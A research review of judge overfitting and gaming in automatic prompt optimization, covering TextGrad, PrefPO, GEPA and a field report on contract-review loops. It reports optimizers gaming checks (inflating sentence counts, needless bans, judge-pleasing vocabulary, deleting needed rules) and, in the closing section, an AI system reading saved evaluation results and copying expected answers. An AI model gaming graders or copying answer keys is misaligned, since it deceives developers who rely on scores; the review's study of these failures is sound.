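In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether written criticism works like a gradient. If it did, it would carry specific information about each error, and false information would do damage. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks, with 30 training questions each: GPQA, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. They ran each version of the experiment 30 times when every new prompt automatically replaced the old one, but only five times when a new prompt first had to beat the old one on a validation set.

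In one version they replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong ones, and test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. In another, they merged steps 3 to 5 into a single request for a better prompt. This did significantly worse only on the logic puzzles, and only when each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. On two of the tasks, even asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions or answers raised accuracy, although criticism usually helped more.

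Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the criticism mostly produces general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to avoid a length limit. It rarely contains a lesson specific to one question. This would also explain why they found no data overfitting when they ran the process for 100 rounds on the same 30 questions. Accuracy on the training questions levelled off after the first pass, and training on wrong answers did not produce prompts that reproduced those answers.

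These results suggest that a TextGrad prompt is more likely to reflect a general belief of the model that criticises it than to contain memorised examples. However, they come from one model and one implementation, and the tests could reliably detect only large effects.

Melcer and colleagues traced one such belief through a run on the logic puzzles in which the judge had not seen the correct answers. The task model answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. The judge concluded that all three were telling the truth, but the puzzle did not contain enough information to determine this for one of them. The criticism then generalized this mistake into a claim that these puzzles have definite answers. After further rewrites, the prompt stated in capitals that they always do.

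The rule was false, but it raised test accuracy because the model was answering "unknown" far too often, and that is seldom the right answer in this set of puzzles. When the evaluation came from an answer key, the prompts tended to include milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", but the model often still gave up early. The false rule shows that a judge's error can pass into a prompt through words alone. It isn't a case of judge overfitting, since accuracy against the answer key went up, but the same rule would lower accuracy on puzzles where "unknown" was often correct.

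### The PrefPO study

The most direct evidence on gaming comes from *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), in which researchers at Distyl AI compared TextGrad with their own method on IFEval. This benchmark has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a banned word. The researchers kept the 148 prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts and named this set IFEval-Hard. The optimizer had to rewrite each prompt separately so that GPT-4o reliably met its requirements.

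Both methods ran for 15 rounds. GPT-4o produced the outputs, and GPT-5 wrote the criticism and the new prompts from a description of the requirements, without correct answers or labels. To choose the final prompt, the researchers ran each candidate 20 times, checked the outputs with a program, and took the prompt with the highest pass rate.

PrefPO keeps a pool of prompts, which here began with the original and a version that GPT-4.1 had reworded. Each round has three steps:

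1. PrefPO draws two prompts at random, and GPT-4o produces an output from each.
2. A judge compares the outputs against the requirements without seeing the prompts. It picks the better output and explains what the other one lacks.
3. A model uses this explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

PrefPO-Minimal is the same except for one added instruction, which tells the rewriting model to make minimal changes.

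Afterwards a different judge, GPT-4.1, assessed each prompt three times alongside its requirements, and the majority verdict counted. Its instructions defined gaming as trying to make a pass more likely by adding restrictions on structure or format that go beyond the requirements.

| Prompts | Passed all 20 runs | Average pass rate | Flagged for gaming | Average length compared with the original |
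|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 12.8% | 1 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 2.2 times |

TextGrad and PrefPO were practically tied on the requirements, since the margin of error on the share of prompts that passed all 20 runs is about 6 points either way. All of these shares may be somewhat high because some prompts may have passed by luck. A prompt that works 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent runs, each task had about 15 candidates, and Singhal and colleagues do not describe fresh runs for the final score. The difference in flags is much too large to be chance, with 127 of TextGrad's 148 prompts flagged against 55 of PrefPO's.

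### Two ways to make passing easier

Singhal and colleagues describe two common exploits, one of which is to change a number in the requirement. For a task that required at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt demanded exactly 65. Language models often miscount, so a model aiming for 50 might write 47 and fail. Asking for 65 lets it fall 15 short and still pass. The grading program checks only that the count is at least 50, so it doesn't penalize the extra length. But the person who wrote the task gets a response about 30% longer than the minimum, and the prompt rules out other lengths the task allowed, such as 52 or 80 sentences. PrefPO-Minimal also reached a 100% pass rate on this task while leaving the requirement at 50.

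The other exploit is to ban words or phrases that the task allows. TextGrad did something similar with a request for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, where the only requirement was that the response end with a particular sentence. The original prompt passed 80% of the time. TextGrad expanded it to 4,002 characters, prohibiting apostrophes, quotation marks, contractions, accented letters and titles anywhere in the poem and adding a checklist for verifying the last line character by character. PrefPO's version has 350 characters, and both versions passed every run.

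"Gaming" is a strong word for some of these instructions. A person who knew that the model miscounts might also ask for a few extra sentences, and a response with 65 sentences does meet a minimum of 50. In APE's rhyming task, by contrast, the selected prompts produced answers that weren't rhymes in any useful sense. The ban on apostrophes is harder to defend, because it changes how the whole poem can sound to protect its last line. Singhal and colleagues write that these shortcuts lower the quality of responses in ways the pass rate misses. That is plausible, but they did not measure response quality.

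### How much the flags show

Nobody compared the GPT-4.1 judge's flags with human verdicts, so its error rate is unknown. Its three votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but it could have made the same mistake in all three votes. The judge was also strict. One worked example in its instructions classifies a prompt as gaming because the prompt bars the required closing sentence from appearing earlier in the response. The judge also flagged an original, unoptimized prompt that asked for startup ideas and a response in English. Singhal and colleagues advise readers to rely more on the differences between methods than on the absolute rates.

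The differences between the methods may partly reflect prompt length. The judge checked every line of a prompt for extra restrictions, and TextGrad's prompts had many more lines. If every stretch of text as long as the original prompt has the same 12.8% chance of being flagged, a prompt r times as long has a 1 − 0.872^r chance of at least one flag. That predicts rates of 87% for TextGrad, 47% for PrefPO and 26% for PrefPO-Minimal. The actual rates were 86%, 37% and 31%. The close match is partly luck, since lengths varied widely within each method and the averages include prompts that were not selected. But it shows that TextGrad need not game the criteria more often per line. It may simply add far too much text. The result is similar for the user, who still gets a prompt with many restrictions.

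In the study, sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI rated how readable, well specified and easy to maintain the prompts were for ten of the tasks, without knowing which method had produced them. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's averaged 2.60. The raters did not assess gaming, so these scores don't show whether TextGrad's prompts game the criteria. The raters also agreed with one another only slightly, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

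The researchers were also comparing TextGrad with their own method, and they designed the measure on which their method won. Distyl AI's announcement, *PrefPO* (2026), says the team tuned the judge to detect gaming but gives no figures for the judge's accuracy. The ranking may still be right, and the published prompts show that TextGrad does add unnecessary restrictions, but the exact rates need an independent check.

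### Is this judge overfitting?

TextGrad only partly meets the first of the three conditions for a documented case, because a judge's opinion guided every rewrite but a program chose the winning prompts. It does not meet the second because the score that rose was the program's pass rate, and TextGrad's judge gave no score to track across rounds. It does not meet the third because the GPT-4.1 judge assessed the prompts rather than the outputs, so no independent measure of quality stayed flat or fell.

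A more relevant result in the PrefPO paper comes from a reasoning task that asks whom a pronoun refers to. Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO on it with and without the correct answers. Without the answers, the judge preferred the output of the better prompt only 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and each rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. With 50 labelled examples, the judge was right 90% of the time and each rewrite raised accuracy by about 11 points.

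Here, following the judge's advice made prompts worse, as measured against an answer key the judge had not seen. But there is no record of a judge's score rising while accuracy fell, and a judge that picks the better prompt about as often as chance may be confused without being biased. On IFEval-Hard, where the requirements are explicit, the judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time without labels, and each rewrite raised the pass rate by about 14 points. Feedback was therefore much more useful when the judge could check the output against a clear rule than when it had to work out the right answer itself.

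### Does comparing outputs in pairs reduce gaming?

Singhal and colleagues offer two hypotheses for PrefPO's lower rate. Picking the better of two outputs is easier than scoring one accurately, so comparison may lead to more cautious edits. PrefPO also rewrites only the losing prompt, which may give bad changes fewer chances to build up.

The second reason fits the design of the two methods. TextGrad's fifteenth prompt has been rewritten 15 times. If every prompt in PrefPO's pool were equally likely to lose, its fifteenth new prompt would be only about three rewrites away from the starting pair. But the difference in rewrites is probably smaller for the prompts the researchers selected, because for 76% of the tasks TextGrad had found a prompt that passed all 20 runs by round five.

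The case for pairwise comparison is weaker. TextGrad's judge criticises an output in words, so the contrast with numerical scoring doesn't quite apply. The experiment also changed several things at once. PrefPO explicitly tells its rewriting model to keep the core task exactly the same, and Singhal and colleagues do not report giving TextGrad an equivalent instruction. This instruction alone might discourage a model from changing "at least 50" to "exactly 65".

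PrefPO-Minimal is the only direct test of smaller edits. The share of its prompts that were flagged was 6 points lower than PrefPO's, or about nine prompts, which could easily be chance. The share of tasks that passed all 20 runs was also lower, by almost 7 points. A more informative experiment would give TextGrad the same instructions to preserve the task and make minimal changes. TextGrad already accepts constraints in ordinary language, so the algorithm would not need to change.

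## How much of a judged gain survives on new questions in DSPy-style pipelines?

In the most detailed study, about half of the gain survived. GEPA, one of DSPy's optimizers, tuned the prompts of a research agent in three separate runs. A score based largely on judges rose by an average of 0.21 on the validation set and 0.11 on 500 new questions. The lost half is data overfitting, and much of it is probably luck from choosing the winning prompts on only 24 validation questions. The surviving half shows no sign of judge overfitting, but the checks for it covered only 48 citations and 12 questions.

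### DSPy programs and MIPROv2

A DSPy program is a series of model calls. For each call, the developer names the inputs and outputs, and DSPy turns this description, called a signature, into a prompt. A question-answering program might use one call to turn a question into a search query and another to turn the search results into an answer. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains that an optimizer can tune the wording of the prompts because the code doesn't depend on their exact wording.

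In DSPy, the developer supplies the metric. *Object Aligner* (2026) notes that the same is true of APE, OPRO and TextGrad. DSPy therefore has no built-in judge to overfit, and the risk depends on the metric each developer writes.

MIPROv2, another DSPy optimizer, tunes both the instructions and the worked examples in a prompt. It first proposes several instructions for each language-model call and runs the program on training examples to collect successful outputs as possible worked examples. It then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using a statistical model of which choices have scored well to choose the next one. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples. If the metric were a judge, the worked examples would be outputs the judge had approved, so the prompt could lead the language model to imitate the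 judge's preferences.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, tunes only the instructions. It needs a training set to learn from and a validation set to compare candidates on. It starts with a pool that contains only the original program, scores that program on the validation set, and then repeats these steps:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
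2. It runs the candidate on a few training examples, typically three, and records a trace of each run, including the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
3. The metric returns a score for each run, along with textual feedback. The feedback might be a compiler error, a list of documents that the search missed, or a judge's reasons.
4. A language model, called the reflection model, reads the prompt, traces, scores and feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
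5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the average score hasn't improved, it discards the new version. Otherwise it scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA finds the candidates with the highest score so far on each validation example. It removes any candidate that another one matches or beats on every example, then draws one of the rest at random, in proportion to the number of examples it leads on. If prompt A leads on six of ten examples, B on three and C on one, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. C keeps a chance even if its average is poor, because it may contain the one rule that solves a hard example. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points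 for always revising the candidate with the best average.

A judge can influence GEPA through its written reasons, which shape the rewrites, as in TextGrad, and through its scores, which decide which prompts survive, as in OPRO. A single random error can also give a weak prompt the top score on one example and keep it in the pool GEPA samples from.

Another risk comes from the published instructions for the reflection model, which tell it to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and add it to the prompt. This helps when the task depends on an unusual convention, but it could also lead the model to copy answers from the training examples.

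### Validation and test scores in the GEPA paper

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition maths, questions that require several searches, and following precise instructions. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score on held-out examples from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 reached 47.8. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised it from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7.

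To study overfitting more directly, Agrawal and colleagues compared each optimized prompt's validation and test scores. They report a smaller gap for GEPA's instructions than for prompts with worked examples. Earlier research had found that worked examples carried over better. They suggest this change is because newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own outputs.

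This comparison covers only the optimized prompts, so it also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two sets. In the competition maths task, for example, the validation questions came from 2022 to 2024 and the test questions from 2025. Comparing gains over the starting prompt would largely remove that problem. The result is also little evidence about judges, because answer keys or programs can score almost all of the tasks. The main exception is answering private queries without leaking personal details, where response quality is half of the problem. Agrawal and colleagues report no human ratings of those responses, so the paper documents no case of judge overfitting for either GEPA or MIPROv2.

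Their results include a clear failure to generalize. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a GEPA variant that merges prompts from different lines of descent lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9% to 28.2%. The original prompt was in the pool, and GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation score, so the prompt it returned can't have scored worse than the original on the 300 validation examples. But the test uses kinds of requirement that don't appear in the training or validation data, and the prompt's instructions apparently didn't extend to them. Ordinary GEPA reached 38.6%.

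The prompts also carried over reasonably well between models. Those tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### A research agent with a citation score

The most useful evidence on judged gains comes from *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, October 2026). Their agent answers a question with a cited report. An orchestrator plans the work and writes the report, and a researcher searches a fixed collection of news articles. They used GEPA to tune the system prompts of both. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran the agent, GPT-5.5 was the reflection model, and smaller OpenAI models were the judges.

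Each report receives a score between 0 and 1:

R = G × (0.25 L + 0.30 T + 0.30 S + 0.15 N)

- G is 1 if the report contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A program settles the clear cases by matching text, and a judge decides the near misses.
- L is the share of citations that link to a page in the collection, which a program checks.
- T is the share of citations whose source is on the same topic as the claim, according to a judge.
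- S is the share of citations whose source supports the specific claim, according to another judge.
- N measures whether the citations are numbered correctly and match the list of sources, which a program checks.

Suppose a report gives the correct answer, with working links, correct numbering and relevant sources, but only half of its citations support their claims. It scores 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.85. The same report would score zero if its answer were wrong.

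The researchers used 24 questions for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test. They kept all questions from the same article in the same set, so no topic appeared in more than one.

In the main run, GEPA tested six new candidates on the validation set. The best one raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the 500 new questions, the same judges and programs gave it 0.781 against 0.702 for the starting prompt, a gain of 0.079. The confidence interval for this gain runs from 0.051 to 0.107, so the score did improve, but by about 60% less than on the validation set. It rose on 287 questions, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66.

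Lumer and colleagues then repeated the optimization twice with different random seeds.

| Run | Validation gain | Gain on 500 new questions | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 | 50% |

The run with the smallest validation gain kept the largest share of that gain on new questions, and did better on them than the first run. A developer using only the validation scores would have ranked these two runs in the wrong order.

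### The memorized answer key

The winning prompts from the main run contained sensible general rules, such as putting the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation, and checking that the cited page supports the claim. The reflection model had also listed training questions with their answers and source addresses, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The answers included a product name and the date of a central bank's policy. These lists made up 52% of the words in the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the words in the researcher's. GEPA's standard request for domain-specific facts may have encouraged the reflection model to include them.

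The answer key does not appear to explain the part of the gain that disappeared. Lumer and colleagues tested this by running the starting and winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The winning prompt scored only 0.090 higher there, close to the 0.079 gain on new topics and well below the validation gain of 0.202. The agent found the correct answer to 92% of the questions with either prompt. On 96 new questions about the training articles, the gain was smaller for articles whose answers appeared in the key (0.071) than for the others (0.154).

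With only 24 questions, each run once, chance typically moves the gain by about 0.065, so a measured gain of 0.090 doesn't by itself rule out a true gain near 0.2. The unchanged 92% is more informative, because it means the agent already found the answers to about 22 of the 24 questions, which left the key little to add. Several of the key's entries also disagreed with the dataset's own answers. A correct key could help much more in a task where the agent often failed to find the answer.

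The question split also makes the answer key an unlikely cause. The reflection model saw only training questions, and the validation questions covered different topics, so a list of training answers couldn't directly supply the validation answers.

Lumer and colleagues also deleted the answer key from the winning prompts and ran what remained on 100 of the new questions. This shortened version beat the starting prompt by 0.047 and the full version beat it by 0.083, a difference small enough to be chance. They describe the shortened version as a hand-written recipe, but it is the optimizer's own work with the answers removed. They don't report running it on the training questions, which would have isolated the key's effect there.

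### How much of the lost gain was luck?

The winning prompt's score fell from 0.874 on the validation set to 0.781 on the new questions, a drop of 0.093, while the starting prompt's score rose from 0.672 to 0.702. The winning prompt's gain over the starting prompt therefore shrank by 0.123, from 0.202 to 0.079.

Luck in picking the top scorer could explain much of this drop, and it probably also inflated OPRO's training scores. The starting prompt's scores on the new questions had a standard deviation of 0.292, so the average of 24 such scores has a standard error of 0.292/√24, or about 0.06. The highest of seven draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard errors above the mean. If all seven candidates, including the starting prompt, were equally good and their scores varied independently, the winner's score would therefore be too high by about 1.35 × 0.06 ≈ 0.08 on average.

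In practice the expected excess is lower, because all the candidates answered the same 24 questions. An easy question raises every candidate's score, so it doesn't help any of them win. The published test results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between the starting and winning prompts' scores on the same question. If every pair of candidates had that correlation, the expected excess would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.38), which reduces it to about 0.06. Real differences in quality would lower it further, since weak candidates are less likely to win by luck.

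The observed drop of 0.093 is somewhat larger than this, but a single run on 24 questions could easily differ from the average by 0.03 or more. Lumer and colleagues also think selection is the most likely explanation. They point out that the difference between the validation and test gains varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs, which would be surprising if the cause were a stable effect such as memorization.

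Losses like this can occur without a judge. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two open models and scored every answer with a program. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the best prompt gained 1.3 points on 100 validation questions but lost 0.8 on 500 new ones. In their simulation, picking the best of nine equally good prompts typically produced an apparent gain of 2.6 points through luck alone. On a set of maths problems, the validation gain was 6.0 points, well above the 1.9 typically produced by luck, and the gain on new problems was 4.4 points.

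Giummarra and colleagues also found a much larger reversal with SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice instead of the prompt. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, the score rose by 15.6 points on the questions used for selection but fell by 3.2 points on new ones. This experiment also didn't use a judge.

### Does written feedback make gains last?

Lumer and colleagues also tested whether the form of the judges' feedback affects how much of a gain carries over. In the standard version, GEPA received a finely graded score and separate comments on links, relevance and support. In the other versions, they rounded the score to three levels, averaged three rounds of judging, or replaced the separate comments with a single number. They ran each version twice, then used the standard judges to score the winning prompts on 120 new questions.

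| What GEPA received | Average validation gain | Average gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine score with separate comments (standard) | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Three-level score with separate comments | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Average of three rounds of judging, with separate comments | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| A single number | +0.040 | −0.021 |

The researchers conclude that separate comments made the gains transfer. This is plausible, because a comment that a page doesn't support a claim identifies a specific problem for the reflection model to fix, while a score of 0.6 doesn't.

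However, the negative result for the single number rests on very little data. In one of its two runs, GEPA accepted no new prompt, so the averages imply that the other run gained about 0.08 on the validation set and lost about 0.04 on the new questions. With 120 questions, chance alone typically moves such a result by about 0.03. The experiment reasonably supports giving GEPA detailed feedback, but it doesn't establish that a single number makes prompts worse.

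Lumer and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a "gaming gap", but the same judge models scored the new questions, so in the standard version the difference measures only data overfitting.

If the judges' random errors were the main cause of the difference between scores on validation and new questions, averaging three rounds of judging should have narrowed it. The difference was about 0.05 with averaging, compared with 0.04 in the standard version. Two runs are too few to settle the matter, but the choice of questions and the agent's own variability may matter more than noise in the judges.

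### Did the reports get better?

The gain of 0.079 on new questions is still mostly a gain in judges' scores, but part of it comes from working links, which a program checks. On 200 of the new questions, the share of links that worked rose from 0.827 to 0.913. Under the formula's weights, links account for just over a quarter of the rise in the citation scores. The rest comes from relevance and support, which judges score.

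To check the judges, one of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the published comparisons cover 45 of them. The judge and the human agreed on whether the source supports the claim 80% of the time. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge accepted a citation the human rejected. They agreed on relevance 78% of the time, and the judge was stricter in all ten disagreements.

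These labels test the judges' accuracy, but not whether a person would see the same improvement from the starting prompt to the winning one. That would require comparing human labels for the two prompts, a comparison the researchers don't report. This matters most for the support score, because seven wrong acceptances and two wrong rejections in 45 citations would inflate it by about 0.11, more than its 0.095 rise. The error cancels if the judge is equally lenient towards both prompts, but if the winning prompt leads to more citations that are close to the topic without containing the specific fact, some of the rise is judge error.

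Rescoring the reports with a judge from another company is a more direct test. Lumer and colleagues did this on 12 questions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 by Claude's scores and 0.069 by the original judges' scores on the same questions. Overfitting to the original judges would have made the gain smaller under a new judge. But if scores vary as much as they did in the main test, a gain measured on 12 questions has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.129 could be due to chance.

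Neither check addresses a possible weakness in the scoring rules. The judge gives each citation a yes or no for support, so a sentence with three facts, one of which is missing from its source, should score zero. If the same facts were split into three sentences that each cite that source, they would score two out of three. The winning prompt tells the agent to split claims this way. Splitting may make the facts easier for readers to check, but it doesn't make them better supported. A judge from another company would give the same extra credit if it followed the same rules. Lumer and colleagues don't measure how much of the gain came from splitting claims.

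In the main run, data overfitting accounts for 0.123 of the 0.202 validation gain, and how much of the remaining 0.079 is judge overfitting is unknown. The study meets the first two conditions for a documented case of judge overfitting, since judges supplied much of the score and the score rose on held-out questions. It doesn't meet the third, because the only independent measure of the gain moved in the same direction as the original judges' scores.

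### Translation prompts and human ratings

A second study gives a small but encouraging result from optimizing against a judge. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, European Association for Machine Translation conference, 2026) compared GEPA's prompts with prompts written by experts at Smartling, a translation company, on three tasks and five models. Programs rather than human raters evaluated the outputs, comparing them with translations and error labels by professional linguists.

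One task was to correct a translation so that it used the terms in a client's glossary. The team tried three metrics for GEPA:

- BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the output shares with a linguist's version;
- HTER, which measures how much editing would turn the output into the linguist's version;
- a judge's score for glossary use, fluency, capitalization and avoiding unnecessary edits.

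They then measured BLEU and HTER for all the resulting prompts on 1,085 test examples. Both were independent measures of the prompts that GEPA had tuned against the judge.

With three of the five models, the choice of metric made almost no difference. With the other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prompts tuned against the judge had the best BLEU and HTER (editing rate) scores. In the single-step version with GPT-5.4-mini, BLEU rose from 0.45 with DSPy's unoptimized prompt to 0.49, and HTER fell from 0.56 to 0.52. Here, optimizing against a judge moved the outputs closer to professional work, though the expert prompt was slightly better on both measures, at 0.50 and 0.50. The paper doesn't report the judge's own scores, so we can't calculate how much of the judged gain was real.

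GEPA used no judge for the other two tasks. In ordinary translation, most differences between expert and optimized prompts were small, but the expert prompt was significantly better with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (BLEU 60.8 against 58.5). In finding translation errors, single-step expert prompts detected errors best with all five models, while GEPA's prompts were often better at classifying them. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues ran GEPA on its lightest setting, so a longer search might have done better. They also cite a 2025 study by He, Naphade and Huang, which found DSPy's optimization unreliable when correct labels were scarce, which is when developers are most likely to turn to a judge.

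In the glossary experiment, the same model served as the judge and the reflection model. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of questions that contain false assumptions, similarly uses Gemini 3 Flash both to score answers from 0 to 5 and to rewrite the prompt. Using one model for both roles could make judge overfitting more likely, because the model that proposes changes probably shares the judge's preferences and may favour the same wording. Human ratings would be especially useful in such cases.

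*Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), which applies DSPy to several tasks, calls human evaluation essential for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which uses GEPA to tune prompts that evaluate the work of AI agents, comes closer to the missing comparison between human and model grades for optimized prompts. A language model graded the results from both GEPA's prompts and manually customized ones, but human annotators graded only the results from the manual prompts. The study therefore can't show whether people would have graded GEPA's results as highly as the model did.

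## What went wrong in working systems that optimized prompts against a judge?

The clearest failure on record comes from Wahi's field report on optimization loops he ran in production, mostly to review contracts. An optimizer rewrote a prompt so that every explanation used the vocabulary the judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects. Two other failures in Wahi's loops also produced misleading scores, one because of a wrong label and the other because of a leaked answer key. Dropbox, Decagon and Nubank have also published accounts of working prompt optimizers. Those accounts describe memorized examples or happier customers, but none describes a case like Wahi's.

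### The loops

Wahi ran about fifty rounds of optimization on ten evaluation suites, usually about five rounds at a time. Each suite is a set of test cases for one kind of review, such as checking whether a contract is complete. The suites have 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20.

To change a prompt, one model diagnoses why cases failed, another drafts an edit, and a third, which Wahi calls the Teacher, reviews the edit. The Teacher is separate from the judge that compares the system's reasons with a human reviewer's.

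### Explanations in the judge's vocabulary

The judge gave too much weight to particular terms. In one case, the system and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The system explained that a contractor can't control whether the target is met, while the reviewer had written that the document was the wrong type of contract. Both reasons are valid, but the judge failed the system's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

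The optimizer used this weakness to raise the score by changing the prompt so that the system began every explanation with a fixed introduction full of the standard names for types of defect. The pass rate for explanations then rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the system's precision in identifying defects (normally the share of flagged defects that are real) did not change.

Wahi found nothing in the edit history that had pointed the optimizer towards the judge's weakness. He argues that the optimizer found the weakness because it was easier to gain points by copying vocabulary than by finding defects more accurately.

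### Does the case meet the three conditions?

The case meets the first condition for judge overfitting, since a judge supplied the score.

The second condition is that the search raised the score, preferably on held-out cases too. The score rose 56.9 points, but Wahi doesn't give a separate held-out figure. Data overfitting is still an unlikely explanation, because a fixed introduction contains nothing specific to one contract and should raise the same judge's scores just as much on new contracts. The pass rate and the precision also appear to describe the same system on the same work. If so, a difference in examples can't explain why only one of them changed.

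The third condition is that an independent measure did not rise with the judge's scores, and precision stayed flat. Precision was independent of the judge, though it may not have been entirely outside the search, because the compliance suites also score whether the system's yes or no matches the reviewer's. If the optimizer was also rewarded for correct verdicts, it is more striking that only the scores for explanations rose.

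Precision measures which defects the system finds, but the judge was grading how the system explained them, so the explanations could have improved while detection stayed the same. Wahi describes the whole gain as a change of wording, but he reports no human ratings of the explanations before and after the edit. Such ratings would have made the case much stronger.

The starting score may also have been too low. If the judge was failing valid explanations because they lacked a phrase, some of the new passes corrected those errors. The final 80.0% could even be closer to the true rate than the original 23.1%. The jump would still mislead a developer, who would read it as an improvement in the system's reasoning.

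Wahi's largest suite had 100 cases, and among suites of that size or smaller, only one with exactly 65 cases could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. The two rates may therefore come from different numbers of cases, for example if the judge graded explanations only where the system had flagged something. The size of the jump would then be less certain, but its direction would hardly be in doubt.

### A wrong label

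In another case, the problem was in the labels. A program converted reviewers' feedback into yes-or-no labels by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. When the text was missing, the program marked the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires, but the program had labelled it compliant. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. To fix this, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the prompt's score but made it worse at the job.

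A bad label caused this failure, although the score rose while the work deteriorated, as it does in judge overfitting. The judge applied the label correctly. A second judge given the same label would probably have reached the same result, so changing judges would not have helped. Finding the error required someone to compare the label with the reviewer's comment. In an ordinary evaluation, the bad label would have produced one wrong mark, but here it caused the optimization loop to remove rules that the system needed for every other contract with the same problem.

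### A leaked answer key

The test environment caused a third failure. In early runs, the system could open files, and its workspace contained saved results from previous evaluations. It listed the files, opened the saved results and copied the expected answer for the current case. Its recorded reasoning in one run includes "We will output this exact string."

These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. After Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the file tools, the score fell to 68.1% (32 of 47). Across six suites, the contaminated runs all scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

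In the clean runs, the system lost its tools as well as the saved answers, which could have lowered some of the scores. In one baseline run without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file first, and Wahi had to put a new instruction above it to stop this. Copying is still clearly the main problem, because the logs show it and because an honest system could have scored at most 46 out of 47. The answer key for the remaining case mistakenly required the system to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation.

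This could happen without any change to a prompt, so it was not overfitting. It would still have ruined a search, because an optimizer has no basis for choosing a good prompt over a bad one if both score 100%.

### The safeguards

Wahi's response was a system called PROCTOR, in which a model's approval can never overrule a fixed check. A component called the orchestrator controls the loop and is the only part that can use tools or apply an edit. The models that diagnose, edit and review see only the text it passes to them. One round has five steps:

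1. The diagnosing model explains why training cases failed.
2. The editing model drafts a change to the prompt.
3. A program checks the draft. It rejects any draft that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions, or tells the system to read files, browse or run commands. It also rejects a draft that breaks the prompt's format or changes the format of the output.
4. The Teacher grades the draft on whether it should work for new cases, is concise, fits the rest of the prompt and gives instructions the system can follow. The editing model gets up to three attempts.
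5. The orchestrator applies the change, reruns the suite, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

The limit on instruction edits rises to five if the diagnosing model finds that the prompt needs restructuring. The loop stops when the pass rate on training cases has not improved for three rounds.

The output-format check exists because an earlier edit asked the system for a list of findings instead of the structure that the scoring program expected. The findings were correct, but the scoring program crashed.

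The Teacher also rejects edits that show signs of memorization, such as copying about ten or more consecutive words from a training case or naming something found in only one case. New examples must use invented details and state the general principle they illustrate. Specific numbers are allowed if they come from the field rather than the test set. For instance, a limit on contract length is acceptable if it comes from a published standard, but not if the editing model inferred it from three failed cases. A program can't reliably make this distinction because the two rules could have identical wording.

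For suites with at least 20 cases, Wahi also sets aside about a fifth of them before the search and keeps that split fixed. None of the models sees those cases, and the orchestrator records only their overall pass rate.

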